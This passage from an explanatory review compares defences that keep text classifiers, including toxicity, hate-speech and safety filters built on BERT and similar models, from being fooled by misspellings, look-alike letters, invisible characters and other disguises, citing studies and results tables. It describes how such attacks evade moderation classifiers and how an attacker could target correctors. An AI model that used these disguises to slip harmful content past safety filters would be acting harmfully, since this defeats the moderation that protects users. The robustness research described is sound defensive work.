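| RoBERTa | 91.9 / 70.0 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 92.7 / 86.9 |
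| XLM-R | 95.1 / 53.7 | 96.3 / 89.6 | 96.2 / 88.1 |

After training on plain sentences, the multilingual model XLM-R did little better than guessing on disguised ones. Training on disguised text raised its score on them by 36 points without reducing its score on plain text. Pairing toxic sentences with neutral ones may have helped, because the program disguised both in the same way. A classifier could not succeed by treating every odd spelling as a sign of abuse, which would penalise harmless writers who spell unconventionally.

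However, the same rules produced both the training and the test sentences, so the 36-point gain shows that XLM-R can learn these disguises, but not that it can recognise ones the experts did not think of. The training also used random-noise augmentation rather than adversarial training. A stricter test would leave one of the five groups out of training, as Eger and Benz did with their ten kinds of damage, or use disguised comments that people wrote.

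### People as attackers

Researchers can also get realistic examples by asking people to attack the classifier. Dinan and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. They retrained the classifier on the successful messages and repeated the process. Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from the Worst*, did the same for hate speech over four rounds, using trained annotators. The retrained classifiers became more robust in both studies, and the annotators in the second study found later versions harder to fool.

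These procedures follow the same loop as automatic adversarial training, but people search for the attacks instead of a program. They make new attacks in each round, and they can use knowledge that a program lacks, such as which insults a particular community would understand.

The gains are weak evidence about misspellings specifically, because participants could change what they said as well as how they spelled it. A writer who wants to get past a classifier may find it easier to use sarcasm or an indirect insult than an odd spelling. The messages also differed from ordinary online writing, because people wrote them for an experiment and could see how the classifier responded. They are more relevant to users who deliberately test a filter than to people who make typing errors.

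### When spelling habits change

Even a classifier trained on genuine comments learns the spellings of a particular time and place. Karpukhin and colleagues note that misspellings can differ greatly between groups of people and between periods, so it is hard to predict which errors a system will encounter. Deliberate misspellings are likely to change fastest, because people trying to avoid a filter have a reason to abandon a spelling once the filter recognises it. They can easily create a new one, perhaps by repeating a different letter.

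Developers can respond by retraining their classifiers. Ye and colleagues give a small example of a system that improved in this way. In 2022 they resubmitted four altered sentences that had fooled Perspective in earlier research. In the earlier studies, altering a word had lowered the sentences' toxicity scores from 0.79–0.92 to 0.07–0.27. In 2022 the altered sentences scored 0.55–0.88. The one with "idiiot" for "idiot" had risen from 0.20 to 0.88.

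Four published examples are weak evidence of general robustness. Google's developers could have trained on those sentences, or the system may now standardise spellings before classifying a comment. Le and colleagues' results from the same year suggest that new attacks still worked. Perspective's score fell to 0.12 when they attacked it with ANTHRO's spellings and TextBugger's edits combined.

To measure how quickly a classifier's accuracy declines, researchers would need to train it on comments from one period and test it on later ones, labeled by readers who know the slang. None of the experiments described above did this or measured a retrained classifier's accuracy on comments arriving at a live website, so their results don't show whether developers should retrain monthly or yearly.

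Some of the work in retraining is easy to repeat. A program like ANTHRO can scan recent comments for new spellings of known words and insert them into old comments that already have labels. Its running time grows linearly with the amount of text, and the altered comments need no new labels as long as the inserted spellings keep the meaning. Training on varied errors may also provide some protection between updates, since it usually improved Eger and Benz's detectors on kinds of damage absent from their training data.

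New vocabulary takes more work to keep up with. If people invent an insult, or start using a harmless word as code for an abusive one, the program has no standard spelling to match it to. Someone has to notice the new usage, find comments that contain it, and label them.

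## Correcting or re-encoding the text compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier, but developers can instead change the text before it reaches the classifier. They can correct the misspellings, which is a form of text normalisation, or replace each word with a code that its misspellings share. In the most direct comparison, correction protected BERT far better than adversarial training did. But correctors also introduce mistakes into correct text, and most have been shown to work only on the kinds of error they were designed to fix.

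### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues compared the two approaches on BERT, using short film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their attacker could swap, drop, insert or replace one inner letter of a word, and tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's answer. For two edits, the attacker kept the most damaging first edit and then tried every possible second edit. This shortcut can miss damaging pairs, so the two-edit figures below are upper limits.

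| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Random-noise augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training gained about one point when the attacker made a single edit, but lost four when the attacker made two. It gained between four and six points when the attacker could use only one type of edit. Even an ordinary open-source spelling checker, After the Deadline, protected BERT much better than either kind of training.

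The word recogniser is a small neural network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended form of each word. It builds on a 2017 design by Sakaguchi and colleagues. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, but not their order. Its input is therefore the same for "beautiful" and "beuatiful". The input is also the same for "form" and "from", which the network has to distinguish by the surrounding words.

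Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser by randomly misspelling words in film reviews and having it predict the originals. This training requires no sentiment labels, so a developer can train the recogniser on any clean text and place it in front of several classifiers.

They suggest that correcting words gives a model a more direct training signal than classifying sentiment does. In adversarial training, BERT's only feedback on a misspelled positive review is that the review is positive. BERT can lower its loss by memorising that one misspelling, which fits its failure on newly attacked words. The recogniser gets feedback on every word, including words unrelated to sentiment, so it has many more chances to learn how misspellings relate to correct spellings.

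The recogniser was trained on the same four types of edit that the attacker used, so its result is better than it would be on other errors. However, both kinds of classifier training also used these types of edit and gained little from them.

### Fewer outputs for the attacker to choose from

The recogniser's main vocabulary has 10,000 words, so there are often words it cannot identify. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling these words: leaving them unchanged, passing them to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replacing them with the neutral word "a". The table above shows results for the third method.

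The second recogniser made the corrections more accurate, but it did not make BERT the most robust. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues define the sensitivity of a recogniser, which measures how many different outputs an attacker can get from it. Take a sentence s and its n permitted misspelled versions s′₁ to s′ₙ. Let W be the recogniser, V the step that converts its output into the classifier's input, and #ᵤ the number of different results. Sensitivity is the average over sentences of the number of different inputs divided by the number of misspellings:

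$$S = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \ldots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

An eight-letter word has 182 permitted insertions, and without a recogniser nearly every one would give BERT a different input. The recogniser's sensitivity to insertions was 19.2% when it passed unknown words on, which would leave an attacker about 35 different inputs to choose from. When it replaced unknown words with "a", the sensitivity was 0.8%, which would leave only one or two.

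The next table compares the three versions. The error rate is the share of words the recogniser got wrong when nearly every longer word was misspelled, and the sensitivity is an average over the four types of edit.

| Treatment of unknown words | Word error rate | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy, one edit | BERT's accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
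| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Replacing unknown words with "a" gave the highest error rate and the highest accuracy under attack, although its lead over the second recogniser was small. A wrong correction does little harm if it is always the same neutral word. An attacker who can produce 35 different fragments is more likely to find one that makes BERT misclassify the text.

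Sensitivity is useful for comparing recognisers on the same type of edit, but not for comparing types of edit. All swaps of inner letters in the same word give the recogniser the same input and therefore the same output. Its sensitivity to swaps was still 17.5%, because a word has only a few possible swaps, and one output divided by five or six swaps is a fairly large fraction. The swaps did not lower BERT's accuracy, which stayed at 88.3% even after two of them.

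The same reasoning explains why Pruthi and colleagues found character-level and subword classifiers easier to attack than word-level ones. A one-edit attack lowered the accuracy of a small word-level network from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of a similar character-level network from 70.3% to 32.6%. Before any defence was added, the word-level network was more accurate under attack than even BERT.

Byte-level models, such as Google's ByT5, read text as the bytes in which computers store it. No word is unknown to them, but a misspelling still changes their input. The character-level network in this experiment was small and trained on a few thousand sentences, so a large byte-level model might do much better. ELMo, which also reads characters, was comparatively robust in Moradi and Samwald's tests, where a program chose the errors without using the classifier. Character input may therefore help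 more with accidental typos than with errors chosen by an attacker.

### One code for a word and its typos

Jones and colleagues extended the idea of limiting the attacker's choices. Their method, robust encodings (RobEn), sorts the 100,000 most common English words into clusters and gives every word in a cluster the same code. A typo receives the code of the most common word it could have come from. A string that is neither a known word nor a typo of one becomes an unknown-word symbol. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on the encoded text.

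Re-encoding is difficult because different words can have the same typo. For example, "aut" could be "at" with an added letter or "aunt" with a dropped one. If "at" and "aunt" have separate codes, "aut" will have the wrong code for one of them. If they share a code, the typo is harmless, but the classifier can't tell the two words apart even when they are spelled correctly.

Jones and colleagues describe this as a trade between stability, meaning that typos seldom change a word's code, and fidelity, meaning that different words keep different codes. Write ρ(w) for the frequency of a word w and B(w) for the set of codes that w can receive after a permitted typo. The stability of a clustering is:

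$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|$$

For fidelity, they represent each word as a list v of zeros with a single one, and each cluster as the average μ of its words' lists, weighted by frequency:

$$\text{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_w \rVert^2$$

If two words with frequencies p and q share a cluster, this formula gives a loss of 2pq/(p + q). The loss from merging two words that each make up 1% of all text is 0.01. Merging one of them with a word a hundred times rarer gives a loss of only about 0.0002, because the classifier can treat the shared code as the common word and will rarely be wrong.

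The simplest clustering maximises stability by grouping any two words that share a typo. This creates long chains of words. "At" and "about" share no typo, but they get the same code because other words connect them. A better clustering starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merge that most improves a weighted sum of stability (weight 0.7) and fidelity (weight 0.3).

Encoding also lets researchers calculate robust accuracy exactly. The attacker in these tests could put one typo in every word of a sentence, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 such versions, and a long review has too many to run a classifier on them all. But the classifier receives only the codes, and most sentences have fewer than nine possible encodings. For 66% of the film-review sentences in SST-2, every permitted version had the same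 encoding. A program can therefore list a sentence's possible encodings and run the classifier on each. If the classifier labels them all correctly, it will label every permitted version of the sentence correctly.

The table gives averages over six classification tasks, followed by the results for SST-2 alone. The first figure in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under attack.

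| System | Six tasks | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% / 6.6% | 93.8% / 8.7% |
| BERT with random-noise augmentation | 83.1% / 12.2% | 92.2% / 17.1% |
| BERT with Pruthi's word recogniser | 78.2% / 35.3% | 89.6% / 53.2% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% / 71.3% | 83.1% / 80.7% |

The real gap under attack is probably even larger. The 71.3% is an exact robust accuracy, but the first three systems were tested with a limited search that tried only a few typos per word, and a more thorough search would lower their scores. The encodings also did better against typos in every word of an SST-2 sentence than the recogniser did against a single typo in its original test (75.0%).

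Jones and colleagues left adversarial training out of the comparison, saying that earlier work found it helps little more than random-noise augmentation does. That matches Pruthi's results, but adversarial training with an attack at every training step might have done better.

The encodings lower accuracy on clean text by ten points on average, and by more than fifteen on MNLI, where the classifier has to compare two sentences closely. Whether they are worth using depends on what share of the texts comes from attackers. By the SST-2 figures, BERT without a defence labels the most texts correctly when that share is below about 9%, the word recogniser does best between about 9% and 19%, and the encodings do best above that. These thresholds assume that all mistakes are equally serious and that attackers are willing to misspell any number of words. Few review sites face such conditions, though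 some spam filters may.

Encodings lose less accuracy on unattacked text when the attacker can make fewer kinds of changes. When the attacker could only rearrange the inner letters of words, Jones and colleagues encoded each word by its first letter, its last letter and its sorted inner letters. Average accuracy was 81.4% with or without the attack, while ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7%.

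### Similar vectors for similar spellings

A less drastic form of re-encoding gives a misspelled word a vector close to that of the correct word, instead of an identical code. Google trained RETVec, a text encoder it released in 2023, to do this.

In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues tried a related method at Facebook to detect "engagement bait", posts that beg readers for likes, comments or shares. The method, Continuous Word2Vec, compares each word with about 385 reference words. For each pair, it divides the length of the shorter word by the number of letters one must change, add or remove to turn one word into the other. A small network converts the resulting numbers into a vector, so a small change in spelling produces a small change in the vector.

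The method worked as intended. A neighbouring-key typo in a word from Facebook posts moved the word's vector by only 1.5% of the average distance between the vectors of two random words, compared with 23% for FastText, an established method that builds word vectors from short runs of letters.

The whole system combined these vectors with two clean-up rules. One removes a character repeated between letters, as in "l.i.k.e", and the other turns look-alike characters into ordinary letters. Bhalerao and colleagues then disguised nearly every word of the test posts in one of ten ways. They report in their summary that the system's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.67, while that of a system based on runs of letters fell from 0.76 to 0.64. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new vectors because the second system did not have the clean-up rules. The full results separate the effect of the vectors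 from that of the rules.

| System | Original posts | Disguised posts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous Word2Vec with clean-up | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with clean-up | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText, half of its training posts disguised | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText with clean-up | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| FastText with clean-up, half of its training posts disguised | 0.787 | 0.750 |

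FastText with clean-up was more accurate on disguised posts than Continuous Word2Vec was on the originals. The Continuous Word2Vec vectors seem to have lost too much fidelity. For example, Bhalerao and colleagues say that "probable" and "provable" would probably have the same list of similarities.

Clean-up raised FastText's AUC on disguised posts by 0.116, and training on disguised posts raised it by 0.014. Doing both was no better than clean-up alone. But this was a weak test of training. The disguises were random, so the training was random-noise augmentation, and the researchers trained only the word vectors on disguised posts, not the classifier that took those vectors as input. The test was also easy for the clean-up rules, which the researchers wrote for five of the ten disguises.

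### Undoing disguises by rule

Simple rules work well on disguised text that a program can restore with certainty. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a set of rules built for hate-speech detectors at Meta. The rules delete invisible characters, convert decorative fonts and look-alike letters to standard ones, remove punctuation from inside words, and restore censored words such as "k!ll". They process about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server processor.

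The detectors in their tests came from the project by Vidgen and colleagues, so they had already gone through one or more rounds of adversarial training against people. The table shows the scores of the detector trained on all rounds.

| Change to the text | Score without rules | Score with rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Invisible characters | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
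| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Punctuation inside words | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Spaces between letters | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Symbols and digits, as in "tex7" | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Typos | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Training the detector on messages that people wrote to fool it had not prepared it for invisible characters, which anyone can copy from a website. The rules that Bitton and colleagues wrote solved that problem completely but did nothing for typos, which none of the rules covered. A rule can delete an invisible character without using any information about English, but it cannot determine whether "hte" should be "the" or "hate".

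The rules also helped much less against texts disguised by people. Security specialists at Meta wrote 98 disguised hateful texts, first from their own knowledge and then with access to the program's code. The detectors averaged 39.5% on these texts without the rules and 41.3% with them. Many of the disguises were typos or symbols that the rules did not cover.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, report a larger benefit from a similar program for a Polish safety classifier. Their program converts look-alike letters, joins spaced-out letters, shortens repeated ones and turns digits back into letters, while leaving web addresses and numbers alone. They disguised 520 harmful requests in six ways. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.496 on the original requests, 0.405 on the disguised ones and 0.473 after clean-up.

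Górski and colleagues also added random noise to the training data, including look-alike letters, digits for letters, missing accents and typos. Without clean-up, the classifier coped fairly well with look-alike letters and missing accents, scoring 0.477 and 0.486. Repeated letters, which were not part of the training noise, lowered its score to 0.296, and clean-up raised it to 0.476. This suggests that clean-up can cover gaps in the training noise, although repeated letters may simply be more damaging than the other changes.

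Górski and colleagues call their test "a partly closed loop" because the program reverses disguises they applied themselves. They conclude only that the program works on disguises they can generate, and do not claim that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it. Facebook's test and most of Meta's have the same limitation, and the results on the security specialists' texts suggest how much this can matter.

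### Correcting words from their context

Rules that ignore context cannot detect a disguise that is itself a real word. "Duck", for example, may mean the bird or stand in for a swear word, depending on the sentence. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) therefore trained a model to recover words from their letters and context. They disguised 70% of the words in a large collection of web pages and comments and had the model predict the originals. The toxicity detector then used the model's internal vectors instead of corrected text.

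For the attack, Kurita and colleagues compiled a list of 50,000 words associated with toxic comments. A program scrambled the listed words, inserted look-alike letters or substituted a similar word, and then copied harmless phrases from the comment to its end. The program did not use the detector, because most people who post abuse have no access to a detector's scores. Kurita and colleagues also trained detectors on comments altered in this way. This was random-noise augmentation directed at toxic words, although they call it adversarial training.

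The table shows the share of disguised toxic Wikipedia comments that each detector caught. On undisguised comments, BERT caught 91% and the denoising model 89%.

| Detector | Trained on clean comments | Trained on disguised comments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60% | 77% |
| Denoising model | 60% | 73% |
| Average of the two | 73% | 80% |

Here training on disguised text helped more than the denoising model did, the reverse of what Pruthi and colleagues found. The difference in attackers probably explains much of this. Kurita's program disguised the training and test comments with the same methods and word list and did not search for the detector's weak points, whereas Pruthi's attacker tried every edit against the retrained classifier. The denoising model also does not need the attacker's word list, which a developer would seldom have, and the table does not reflect this advantage.

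Averaging the two detectors' outputs gave the highest figures, but part of the gain came from labelling more comments toxic. After training on clean comments, the average caught 13 points more of the disguised toxic comments, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was no better than either detector's alone. After training on disguised comments, the average had the best F1 score, 0.628 compared with 0.614 for BERT.

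In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) used ATINTER, a version of Google's T5 language model, to rewrite the whole text before classification. They trained it to restore film reviews and other texts that TextFooler had altered, including the partly altered versions from each step of the attack. They also included unaltered texts so that it would learn to leave those alone.

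TextFooler replaces whole words, so this training exposed ATINTER to no artificial misspellings. The next table shows how often a BERT classifier resisted a different attack, DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

| Collection | No defence | Adversarial training | ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.6% | 10.1% | 25.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 22.3% | 18.1% | 32.5% |
| AG News | 38.9% | 39.7% | 49.7% |
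| MNLI | 4.2% | 6.9% | 9.5% |

Rewriting did better than adversarial training on all four collections and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point, whereas adversarial training lowered it by four points on SST-2. Still, the misspelling attack succeeded against the rewritten text half the time on news and three-quarters of the time on SST-2. Training the rewriter on misspellings might help. On SST-2, increasing its size from 60 million to three billion parameters raised average resistance to the study's five attacks from 22% to 46%.

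ATINTER also protected classifiers it had not been trained with. The version trained on film reviews raised resistance to TextFooler from 5% to 25% for RoBERTa on the same task, and from 18% to 31% for a BERT news classifier. An organisation with many classifiers could therefore maintain one rewriter instead of retraining each classifier, though the film-review version barely helped on MNLI.

### The costs of changing the text

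A corrector processes every text, including those with no errors, so its mistakes affect ordinary writers. Pruthi and colleagues tested their recogniser on 200 pairs of news sentences, using a classifier that judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The version that replaces unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs from 89.0% to 84.0%, because it changed the names of people and organisations. Leaving unknown words unchanged avoided this loss and kept accuracy at 81.5% after two edits, compared with 31.0% without a defence.

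In the tests by Jones and colleagues, the recogniser lowered accuracy on clean text by eight points on average, but by only four on film reviews. A positive review usually remains positive when a name is lost, whereas a comparison of two sentences may depend on the name. In Pruthi's test, adversarial training lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by less than one point.

Slang poses a similar problem. If a new insult is missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, the recogniser may replace it with "a" and so remove the only toxic word from a comment, even if the attacker misspelled nothing. Unknown words can also be hard to correct because English has many short, similar words. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary entries that are one letter away from "like".

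Correction can also remove information that the writer intended, such as the emphasis in "goooood" or the dialect meaning of "he be working", before the classifier receives the text. Adversarial training trains the classifier to give the standard and unusual versions the same label, but the classifier still receives the original text.

Bhalerao and colleagues note that people under repressive governments may disguise their writing to avoid surveillance, and urge developers to consider this before using methods that correct such text. The concern also applies to adversarial training, but a corrector is easier to reuse because it works with whatever classifier comes after it.

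Running a corrector also takes time. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier. Rules are faster, and they are easier to update because a developer can write one more rule for a new disguise instead of collecting examples and retraining.

Finally, an attacker can target the corrector itself. Meta's program ignores words with only a few punctuation marks inside them, so an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target their rewriter. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would not see its output scores, but they did not test it.

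### Using both

Bitton and colleagues recommend using rules to handle disguised characters and retraining to handle changes of wording. This division makes sense because their rules restored text with invisible characters almost perfectly, which retraining had not achieved, but no character rule can help with sarcasm or a newly invented insult.

Ordinary typos are harder to handle because the corrector has to guess the intended word. For these, the classifier should train on the corrector's output, since clean text doesn't include the errors that the corrector introduces into names and slang. Jones and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training on encoded text, and Facebook's developers applied their clean-up rules to both the training and the test posts.

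Adversarial training can follow the same principle if the developer attacks the corrector and classifier together, keeps the misspellings that the classifier still gets wrong after correction, and trains the classifier on the corrector's output for them. Pruthi and colleagues did not try this. The combination would probably need fewer examples than ordinary adversarial training, because a corrector with low sensitivity turns most of the attacker's misspellings into the same few inputs.

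A developer might also give the classifier the original text along with the corrected version, to preserve emphasis and dialect. That would give attackers back much of the control over the classifier's input that the corrector had taken away. BERT's accuracy under two edits was almost ten points lower when Pruthi's recogniser passed unknown words on unchanged than when it replaced them with "a". Keeping the original spelling is therefore safer for a sentiment classifier, which the people writing the text have little reason to attack, than for a spam filter.
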